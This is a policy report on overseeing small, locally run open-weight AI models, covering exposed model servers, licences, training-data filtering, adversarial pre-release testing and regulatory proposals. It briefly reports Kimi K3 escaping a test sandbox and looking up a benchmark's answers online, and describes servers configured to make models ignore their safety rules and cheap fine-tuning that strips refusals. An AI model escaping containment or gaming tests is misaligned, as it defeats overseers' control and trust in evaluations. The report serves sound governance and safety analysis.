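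Ansari explains that a state can run the model on its own infrastructure, out of reach of a provider's filters, logs and limits. But anyone with a good laptop can do the same with a small open-weight model. Ansari rates all seven enforcement mechanisms as adequate against a deployer with few resources, which makes sense if the deployer rents a commercial service but hardly if they have downloaded the model. Access to a model used to be a reasonable guide to an adversary's resources, and small models make it less reliable.

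Fine-tuning can remove safeguards that developers trained into a model, but it does not remove controls that a provider runs outside the model. A moderation filter on a cloud platform, for example, still works after a customer retrains the model. Someone who runs the model on their own laptop can also turn off any such filter.

Ansari's ratings apply to major commercial providers. Ansari acknowledges that local use limits their coverage but does not rate it separately. In Ansari's account, a model on a personal machine with no network supervisor has no shared monitoring at all, so the count of fifteen is encouraging mostly for models run in data centres.

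### Model servers that anyone can reach

Private local use is nearly impossible to count from outside, except in the unusual cases where people accidentally or deliberately connect their models to the public internet. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a joint scan with the internet-mapping company Censys that found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once. Only about 23,000 appeared over a hundred times, but they accounted for roughly three quarters of all sightings. Some machines may have been counted more than once because home internet addresses change.

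Other counts are much lower. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) found 12,269 servers in February that required no authentication. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, on the blog insecurestack, repeated a search that had found 1,139 servers in September 2025 and got more than 25,000 in April 2026. Better indexing by the search engine explains part of that rise, though probably not all of it, according to the blog. The two 2026 counts are fairly close to SentinelLABS's 23,000 persistent servers. That number is probably a better guide than the headline figure to how many servers are available at any one time.

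The models on these servers are mostly small and compressed. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the compressed formats that SentinelLABS saw used 4 bits per parameter. Nearly half the servers advertised that their models could call other software, so a stranger who reached one might be able to use that software as well as generate text.

SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could see only instructions that the servers revealed. People also remove safety rules for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction. The scan measured what was exposed and how people had set it up, but not what anyone used it for.

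Criminals can use exposed servers to generate spam while the owners pay for the electricity, and traffic from a home connection looks to many websites like an ordinary person's. A cloud company can disable a server in one of its data centres, but there may be no one with the authority to act on a server in somebody's house. SentinelLABS couldn't assign 16–19% of the servers to a type of network.

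Misuse is much easier to document on hosted services, where the provider keeps records. Anthropic's report, for example, does not include criminals who use only local models. Records of misuse therefore make hosted models look worse, relative to local ones, than they are.

Still, the criminals who do appear there went to some trouble to use a service whose provider could watch them. They stole, resold and rotated keys when they could have downloaded a model for free. One group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed. These groups apparently thought a better model was worth the risk of detection.

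That preference could change as downloadable models improve. Epoch AI showed in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. GLM 5.3 was the strongest open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, well ahead of the models people run on laptops, but the experiment shows how much an attacker can do without depending on a closed model's provider. Anthropic notes that anyone can also download software that organises AI agents into an automated attack, so an attacker banned from Claude may keep the rest of the set-up.

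### What a survey of victims can show

Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls that Epoch AI ran with the research company Ipsos in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, and in September. The polls found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. If AI were causing a wave of cybercrime, more people might have reported being victims.

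This is some evidence against a sudden, very large rise in attacks on ordinary people. A smaller rise would be easy to miss, because cybercrime was already common. Pew Research Center surveyed 9,397 US adults in April 2025 and found that 32% had been the target of an online scam or attack in the past year.

A rough calculation shows how much a poll could miss. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a separate survey with Ipsos, had 2,015 respondents. If two polls of that size each found a rate near 32%, the 90% margin of error on the difference between them would be

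1.645 × √(2 × 0.32 × 0.68 / 2,015) ≈ 2.4 percentage points.

A rise of 2 percentage points would be hard to tell from chance, yet it would mean about five million more American victims. Weighting the answers to match the population would widen the margin of error further.

The polls also asked individuals, while many of the attacks in Anthropic's report hit governments and companies. At one airline, criminals reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Passengers may not learn of a theft like that for months, if ever.

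The comparison is even less informative about local models. People could already run them in June, so a flat line over the summer doesn't show how much harm they were causing by then. Fraud victims also can't tell whether the fraudster used a local model, a hosted one or none.

Later figures are less reassuring, but they don't show the cause any more clearly. The security company Sygnia recorded three times as many attacks in October 2026 as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026). Other companies' counts stayed near the previous year's level. Both polls took place before that month.

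### Privacy and the cost to lawful users

Most chatbot users are doing nothing wrong, but the logs that help to catch criminals also record their conversations, which may be about an illness, a debt or a plan to leave their job. Hackers might steal those records or a court might demand them, even if the provider has promised to protect them. If the model runs entirely on the user's device, the provider has no such record to lose or hand over.

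This seems to be a strong argument for local use, especially for people who have reason to fear the authorities. Anthropic's report includes surveillance systems that its customers tried to build to identify and monitor dissidents. A dissident might reasonably prefer that no company had a record of their questions.

Local use gives this protection only if the user sets it up properly. On the exposed servers, strangers could send requests to the model, and LeakIX found that in some cases they could also copy a company's privately fine-tuned weights.

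It is also unclear whether privacy laws, which differ between countries, allow inspection as detailed as effective enforcement would need. Ansari argues that inspecting individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting.

Any monitoring filter also produces false alarms, and when misuse is rare these can far outnumber the real ones. To take invented numbers, suppose a service handles a billion requests a day and one in 100,000 is malicious. A filter that catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful ones would catch 9,500 malicious requests but also flag about a million lawful ones, so 99% of its alarms would be false. Blocking every flagged request would inconvenience many innocent people, and sending them all to human reviewers would expose many private conversations.

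The burden falls mostly on people whose lawful work resembles crime. Security testers try to break into systems with the owner's permission, and their results can look the same as an attacker's. One criminal in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. If a provider is too strict with requests for this kind of work, honest testers have good reason to switch to a local model, and the provider can no longer monitor them either.

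Hosted services can offer more privacy than they usually do. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a chip that can prove which software it is running while hiding the data from the machine's owner. In principle, a provider could run both the model and its filters inside one, so that the filters still blocked harmful requests but staff couldn't read ordinary conversations. The hardware exists, but when Ansari checked, none of the four providers offered this option through the APIs for their hosted models. Enclaves would also make it harder for a provider to compare requests across accounts, which is how it can find a group that splits its work into innocent-looking pieces.

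## Usage policies, licences and safeguards inside the model

A usage policy lists what people may not do with a model. On a hosted service, the provider can enforce the policy by closing accounts. If the model is downloadable, the policy becomes a licence term, and the developer has to find the person who broke it and go to court to enforce it. Any other restraint on a downloaded model has to be in its weights.

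### One model under two sets of rules

People can use Google's Gemma 4 through Google's API or download it. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked which rules applied to a home-made coding tool built on the model. The answer was that Google's API terms and Prohibited Use Policy applied, because the tool sent its requests to Google's servers. According to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), the downloadable version comes under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence.

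Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers its hosted services, bans, among other things, content that relates to child sexual abuse, content that helps violent extremists, and instructions for breaking the law. If Google catches a customer doing any of this, it can cut off their access before resolving any dispute.

Gemma 4's licence, Apache 2.0, has no list of banned uses. Anyone may use, change and pass on the model, but those who pass it on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. Criminal law still applies, so using the model for fraud is a crime even though it doesn't breach Google's licence.

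### What the licences of small models require

| Model | Licence | Banned uses | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta's own | Listed in a separate policy | Credit Meta; companies with over 700 million monthly users need permission |
| Gemma models before Gemma 4 | Google's own | Listed in a separate policy | Pass the same restrictions on to later users |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | Keep notices and mark changed files |
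| Muse Glimmer 30B | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | Keep notices and mark changed files |
| Bonsai 27B | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | Keep notices and mark changed files |

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified in April 2026, still apply to the older Gemma models and are the strictest of these. They incorporate the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which bans content that violates other people's rights and any help with dangerous, illegal or malicious activities. Anyone who shares a copy must bind the recipient to the same restrictions. The terms also cover models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma, so distillation doesn't formally remove the restrictions.

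If a user breaks the terms, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". Remote restriction could work for a copy on a hosted service, but a copy on someone's laptop can run without contacting Google.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) similarly makes Meta's Acceptable Use Policy part of the licence, even for a model with a billion parameters. People who notice a violation can report it to Meta by email, but nobody else is likely to notice one if the user runs the model alone at home.

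Google and Meta both released their newest small models under Apache 2.0. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed Meta's switch from the old Llama licences, calling them "janky". The hosting company Baseten mentions a usage policy for Muse Glimmer as well as the licence. Apache 2.0 contains no such policy, so the policy's legal force would depend on how Meta attached it and whether the user agreed to it.

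### Enforcing a licence

Free licences can be enforceable in the United States. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a hobbyist had published software for controlling model trains under a licence that required users to credit the source and describe their changes. A company used the code in its own product without doing so. The appeals court held that these requirements were conditions the hobbyist could enforce under copyright law.

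The case was easier than most cases about misuse of a model would be. The defendant was a company selling a product, so the hobbyist could find it, obtain the product and compare the code. The dispute was also about how the company had copied the software, whereas Google or Meta would have to prove what someone had done with a model in private.

Copyright also may not cover model weights, since an algorithm sets the numbers rather than a person. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on contract law, which generally binds only people who accepted the terms. To address this, Google treats any use of Gemma as acceptance, wherever the copy came from. A court might not agree if the user got the file from a stranger and never saw the terms. Google's terms also send all disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California, and a judgment from there may be hard to enforce against someone in another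 country.

These licences add little protection against crime. A fraudster who ignores the threat of prison is unlikely to worry about breaching a contract, and the victim normally can't sue under a licence between the fraudster and Google. The terms matter more for companies that do something legal but banned by the policy. A company that sells a Gemma-based product can be identified and located, and it probably has a lawyer who reads licences. Developers who switch to Apache 2.0 lose most of that influence over businesses but very little control over anonymous users.

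### Why release is permanent

Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't make them delete it or switch to a corrected version. People who have the model can also pass on altered copies, such as PrismML's compressed versions of Qwen3.6 27B. If Alibaba took down its original model, those copies would still be available.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service in July 2026 and published the weights later that month, under a licence that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes as restrictive. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the model escaped a test sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain it) in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could still change the model on its own servers, but not the copies that other people had downloaded.

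Because releasing a model's weights is permanent, mistakes last longer. Suppose researchers find a serious flaw two months after launch. If the developer fixes a hosted model that day, users were exposed for two months, but if people keep using downloaded copies for another two years, the exposure lasts 26 months. The benefits last longer too, since nobody can take a useful open model away from a hospital or a researcher who relies on it.

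A developer who is unsure whether to publish a model's weights therefore has a reason to wait, because publication can't be undone and a month's delay loses only a month of benefits. This argument is strongest when the developer expects to learn something during the delay, for example from outside tests. It is weaker if an equally capable open model is already available, because waiting then does little to limit access to those capabilities.

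The developer also has to judge what the model could do after release, when someone may retrain it, connect it to new tools or use methods that nobody has invented yet.

### Removing dangerous material before training

Further training can cheaply undo a model's refusals. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a large open model. Refusal training mostly leaves the model's knowledge of the refused topics in place. A developer can instead try to stop the model from learning that knowledge.

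O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary text and some on text with material relevant to biological threats removed.

Their filter had two stages. The first looked for terms from a list of suspicious keywords, and about 92% of the documents in the main training set passed with no further check. In the second, a small classifier read the flagged documents and decided which were a concern, so that fewer harmless biology texts were caught by mistake. The classifier needed 0.83% of the compute used to train the model. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set.

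The team tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version that didn't show the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

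The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, but the models still resisted relearning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled it, so a user could remove it by accident, but the same retraining did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

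This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is a small amount of retraining. That is about 1/1,800 of the original training data, and the retraining took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent. The experiment shows that filtering can stop someone with a small budget and a ready-made collection of text, but not how well it would work against a group that could spend thousands of times as much.

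Filtering also failed to protect the models when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking helped here, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone. But every defence they tested failed when someone both retrained the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

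This limit matters for local models, since users can connect them to a search engine or a folder of papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for dangerous information could also read it without a model, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact in an abstract, but the argument is less convincing if the model can combine many papers that the user wouldn't understand.

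It is unclear whether filtering would work as well for heavily overtrained models. The filtered models had about 80 training tokens per parameter, while recent small models often have thousands. A developer who trains on 28 trillion tokens has about fifty times as much text to filter, so a filter that misses the same share of documents would let through about fifty times as many. The missed documents would be just as rare relative to the rest, though, and small models are bad at learning rare material. Only an experiment at that scale could show which effect is larger.

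Removing part of the material from the training data may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its gpt-oss models and roughly halved the share of several other biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. With both models' refusals removed, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. This is plausible because a model trained on something fifty times instead of a hundred may still learn it.

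### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering

Moonshot took a similar approach to hacking, removing material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data so that the model wouldn't extend what freely available models could do. It launched the model in October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed in early November that the weights were public.

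Constantin gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The unfiltered version of the new model solved 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered version solved 81%, so filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

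By Moonshot's measure, the cuts achieved their stated aim. K3.1 Pro is now slightly worse at hacking than DeepSeek's open model, which it would have outperformed without the cuts. For network defenders, the difference between 81% and 85.7% probably matters less than the fact that several open models can now do most of these tasks.

Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because it uses the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a bug has most of the skills needed to exploit one. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot presumably couldn't have removed much more hacking ability without losing some of the coding ability that makes the model attractive.

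The timing of the filtering probably matters too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so the filtering could affect only the later stages and not anything K3 had already learned about attacks in pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the beginning. Moonshot's scores also don't measure how much of the lost ability someone could restore by training the model on the missing material.

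### Testing an open model before release

In the past, developers of open models often reported how frequently a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argue that this tests the wrong thing, because an attacker can change the model first. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace's team tried to make the most dangerous version of it they could.

They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they removed the larger model's refusals and trained it further in biology and hacking, using OpenAI's own methods. They did not release the resulting models.

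One biology test shows why the retraining was necessary. The version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than human experts. However, the retrained version was still worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

OpenAI used the results to answer two questions, the first being whether an attacker could retrain gpt-oss-120b to reach the level the company calls "High". In biology, this means the model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach that level in biology or cybersecurity. In both areas it did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below "High". In separate biology tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3.

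OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored about as well as the released version. The retrained version usually scored highest of the open models, but mostly by small margins. In the SecureBio tests, it was about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web access. The real difference is probably smaller, because Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model, and an attacker could retrain the others too.

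OpenAI gave this second question more weight than usual because it could do so little after release. The question is sensible for one developer but works less well across an industry. If ten developers in turn release a model 3 points better than the last, each can truthfully call its contribution small, though together they add 30 points. A fixed limit such as "High" prevents this, provided developers don't move it.

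The results also become outdated, because they describe what a skilled team could do in August 2025, and people can still combine the same weights with better search tools or training methods. This is less worrying for gpt-oss, since an attacker in 2027 would probably start with a newer open model. It matters more for a model that remains the best one available to download for a long time.

Outside testers can sometimes examine a model between its hosted launch and the publication of its weights. Moonshot left up to eleven days for Kimi K3 and twelve for K3.1 Pro. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3 before its weights were published. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber tasks. Eleven days is enough for automated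 tests, but hardly enough for an attempt like OpenAI's to find out how dangerous retraining could make a model. The tests also protect people only if the developer is willing to postpone the release in response to the results.

### Whether small size limits the danger

A small model can store fewer facts, which gives some protection against misuse that requires a lot of rare knowledge. Even gpt-oss-120b, with web access and extra training, could not match experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. A model that fits on a phone would probably do worse. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain gpt-oss-20b because they expected the larger model to be more dangerous.

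Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data protects less when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* found this even in models small enough to run on a laptop. The test questions were easy for anyone who had the relevant abstract, however, so the experiment shows that a small model can read a passage, not that it could plan a difficult project.

A model's size is a poor guide to its skills. K3.1 Pro has about as many parameters as K3 but solves more than twice as many hacking tasks because of how Moonshot trained it. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash did better than the released K3.1 Pro on the same test. If it is about as large as V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, it beat a model roughly ten times its size. At that size it could probably also run on a high-end laptop when heavily compressed, as V4 Flash does. Compression would lower its score,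 but perhaps not by enough to make it harmless.

Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes Meta's view that well-trained small models can approach frontier performance on targeted tasks. Meta meant this as a reason to use them for coding and office work, but it applies equally to a criminal who needs a model to do one thing well.

Some misuse doesn't require a very capable model. Someone sending thousands of scam messages needs cheap, fluent text, which small models have offered for years. A larger model may be no more useful for this kind of fraud than a small one that costs almost nothing to run.

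Developers of small models therefore can't skip testing just because their models have few parameters, but thorough testing is expensive relative to training the model. Trying to match the attacker in OpenAI's study would cost at least $1 million in computing, while training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 cost about $0.8 million by the earlier estimate. A large company can test its biggest open model and assume that the smaller ones in the same family are less dangerous. A small company that makes only small models can't rely on such a result, and might have to spend more on the test than on the model.

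## Proposals for overseeing models that run anywhere

Nobody can monitor a downloaded model remotely, but oversight can take place before release, or it can rely on the companies that supply models and hardware or on the potential targets of an attack. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that existing rules for frontier AI largely agree on what developers should do, such as assess and reduce risks, but differ on what to govern. That choice matters a lot for small models, because criteria designed for giant models usually don't cover one that fits on a laptop.

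A useful test case is a model with 30 billion parameters, about the size of Meta's Muse Glimmer:

| Proposal | Who carries the duty | What triggers it | Does it reach a 30-billion-parameter model on a laptop? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate the company | Large AI developers | Yearly spending on AI | Before release, if a large developer made it | Compliance work for a few big firms |
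| Regulate tested capability | The model's developer | A dangerous test result | Before release, if someone runs the test | Testing, which can cost more than training |
| Check cloud customers | Cloud companies | Heavy use of rented chips | Its training, but not its use at home | Records about customers |
| Regulate distribution | Download sites, app stores, makers of operating systems | Listing or installing a model | Partly, since users can get round it | Inspection of people's devices |
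| Put controls in chips | Chip makers and owners | Amount of computing, or location | Hardly | Years of development, and remote control of hardware |
| Limit training worldwide | Governments | 10²² FLOP of training | Stops many new models but leaves existing ones | A halt to much AI development |
| Give defenders a head start | Leading developers and likely targets | A dangerous new ability at the frontier | Indirectly, by making attacks harder | Security work by the targets |

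### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models. The law might, for example, cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The paper leaves the exact duties open, but a covered company might have to report regularly on any dangerous new abilities in its models and how it looked for them.

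Their main complaint about compute thresholds is that such thresholds miss small, capable models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A rule that applies to the company covers such a model automatically. It also avoids arguments about whether to count failed training runs or when an altered model becomes a new one. A company could try to split its spending between subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one.

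This would cover several of the best laptop models, because their developers, Meta, Google and OpenAI, each spend far more than $1 billion a year on AI. It would probably not cover Liquid AI, PrismML or Edge0. Alibaba may well spend enough, but an American regulator has little power over a Chinese company.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure inside the firm can make a safe product risky overnight. They contrast this with drugmakers, whose actions don't usually make a medicine more dangerous after it ships. The bank comparison suits hosted models well, but a downloaded model is more like a medicine, so supervising the company achieves much less once people have downloaded the weights.

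They accept that their proposal would not be enough if models well behind the frontier became dangerous, and that they don't have a very good answer to that problem. Strict rules on who may possess or use powerful models might be necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. They are more confident about investing heavily in making infrastructure harder to attack.

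A related idea is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules bind its members by law. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one for AI. It would enforce its own rules, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Its rules would bind all frontier developers, but presumably not a small company that makes only small models.

### Triggers based on tested capability

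A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability, whatever its size. In principle this suits small models best. The law would cover a 30-billion-parameter model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but exempt a harmless model trained with ten times the compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a trigger would backfire. If a company takes on legal duties only when it finds a dangerous ability, it has a good reason not to look. Experts also disagree about which test results are worrying, and an ability may emerge during training, when it is hardest to measure. They see producing better evidence as one of regulation's main purposes for now, so they think requiring that evidence before regulation can apply makes little sense.

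The law could remove developers' incentive to avoid testing their models by making tests mandatory. But it would then need another trigger, such as compute, spending or the publication of weights, to determine which developers must test. Publication seems the natural choice for local models, because the developer loses control of the model at that point.

A determined attempt to find out how dangerous a small model could become may cost more than training it, so requiring one would burden small developers most. A regulator could reduce the cost by requiring a cheap automated test for every released model and a full investigation only for those that score well on it. The test would miss some models that become dangerous only after retraining.

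### Cloud companies, download sites and devices

Several researchers want cloud companies to check who rents large numbers of AI chips, as banks have to check who their customers are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) includes this among twenty ways to govern AI through the hardware it needs. The cloud company would verify the customer's identity, find out who owns the business and ask what the chips are for. It could also add up the customer's hours of chip time, without reading any data or code, and raise a warning as the total approached a legal limit.

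Much of this is practical already, because cloud companies collect most of the necessary information for billing. In one set of tests, software distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise what they are doing. A customer could also, in theory, split the training among companies that don't compare records. The language model BLOOM, for example, took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which a customer could present as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP.

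Counting chip time is much better for detecting the training of a model than the adaptation of one. At the speeds assumed earlier, training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes about 400,000 hours of chip time, while the biology retraining by O'Brien and colleagues took 34 hours. A cloud company would easily notice the Llama training but has no reason to notice the biology retraining.

Ansari's later paper on running models also treats the marketplaces that distribute them as possible intermediaries. The law could require download sites to check who uploads a model, ask for safety test results before listing it and remove models that a regulator considers dangerous. This would affect most casual users, who look for models on well-known sites, but it would be less effective against copies. A site can recognise an identical file by its digital fingerprint, but quantizing or fine-tuning the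 model changes the fingerprint, and people can share a 17-gigabyte file on a cheap memory stick.

An app store can refuse apps that include a banned model. This works better on phones than on laptops, because the store is often the only easy way to install software on a phone. The maker of an operating system could go further and block every unapproved model, but that would take a great deal of surveillance, because it would have to inspect files on everyone's computer. A determined user could still avoid the block by installing a different operating system, and the most dangerous users would be the most likely to do so.

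### Controls inside chips

Some mechanisms in Ansari's hardware survey would work inside the chip. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits count down an allowance as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner gets a new licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100.

Another design would verify roughly where a chip is. The chip replies to coded messages from servers in known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip must be close to the server. This could help governments find smuggled chips. One estimate puts the cost of setting up and maintaining the system at under $1 million over several years.

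Ansari considers a software version of location checking nearly ready, but off-switches and counting circuits still need research. Chip makers might need 18 months to four years to develop them, and they might take another four years to spread widely enough. A programme that began now would therefore take five and a half to eight years, and graphics cards that people already own would still lack the circuits.

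Even then, a counter would do little to restrict small models. A 1,000-token answer from a 30-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP, which an H100 at full speed can do in 0.06 seconds. Any allowance large enough for ordinary use of a graphics card would also allow a few dangerous answers. Counting makes sense for training runs, where the amount of arithmetic is enormous and gives some indication of what the resulting model can do.

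A laptop's owner can also tamper with it in private. Ansari argues that chip controls don't have to be perfect, but should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and smaller groups, and should ensure that a government's cheating leaves traces inspectors can find. This is sensible for data centres that inspectors visit, but inspectors will not check every home computer.

The strongest controls also raise the strongest political objections. A remote off-switch would give the few countries that produce advanced chips, especially the United States, power over everyone else's computers. Ansari expects many governments to find that unacceptable.

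### A worldwide limit on training

The strictest proposal comes from MIRI's technical governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming much more capable. The team fears that an AI far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. The treaty's limits are low enough to affect many small models, though these are not the team's main concern.

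For ordinary models, the 6ND rule turns the draft's limits on new training runs, and on further training of existing models, into numbers of tokens:

| Parameters | Approval needed (10²² FLOP) | Ban on further training (10²³ FLOP) | Ban on new models (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.7 trillion | 17 trillion | 167 trillion |
| 8 billion | 0.21 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 21 trillion |
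| 30 billion | 0.06 trillion | 0.56 trillion | 5.6 trillion |
| 70 billion | 0.02 trillion | 0.24 trillion | 2.4 trillion |

The ban would cover many current laptop models. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which puts the 8-billion-parameter version at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the median ratio of training tokens to parameters that Huang and colleagues found for models of 10 to 100 billion parameters, a 30-billion-parameter model would be trained on 6.3 trillion tokens, slightly more than the ban allows. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, at 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, would be legal with approval.

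Overtrained models reach the treaty's limits sooner, but the limits restrict mixture-of-experts models less. If a 30-billion-parameter model uses only 3 billion parameters per token, its developer can train it on 56 trillion tokens before reaching the ban. Developers who wanted to make good laptop models under the treaty would probably switch to this design.

To get approval, the developer would have to submit all its training code and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the training site and agree in writing before training began. They would also check that the code used only methods on an approved list. At the chip prices assumed earlier, 10²² FLOP costs about $11,000, so these rules would apply to projects that a university department could afford.

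The draft would leave people free to run the models they already have. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them with public weights, and Scher and colleagues accept that it isn't feasible to stop people from using them. They would require monitoring only for groups of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 and have as much memory as 40 RTX 5090 cards. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

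Small-scale fine-tuning would also not require approval. The biology retraining by O'Brien and colleagues used about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/800 of the approval threshold. The treaty would slow the arrival of better small models, but someone could still teach a dangerous skill to an existing one.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would give up useful AI abilities, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse the new powers. The draft allows exceptions for technologies such as medical devices and self-driving cars. They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

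### How the limits would erode

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to enforce limits like these. Barnett also worked on the draft treaty, so this account of the treaty's weak points comes from a supporter.

The biggest weakness is that training methods keep improving. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At the lowest rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 10²² after about four years, and developers could then train it without approval. At the highest rate, this would happen in about 13 months. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to regulate ordinary computers.

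This is why the draft treaty also restricts research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but think the treaty can't work without them. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the restricted research, which would make interviews and whistleblower schemes practical. A new idea could still spread quickly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2.

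Developers might also spread one large training run over many small groups of chips connected by the internet. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents this way. Governments could respond by lowering the memory limit for private groups of chips, but this would bring the limit closer to the hardware that enthusiasts own.

Extra computing at the time of use weakens the limits too, though Ruiloba Portilla, whose project Barnett mentored, concluded that training thresholds remain workable.

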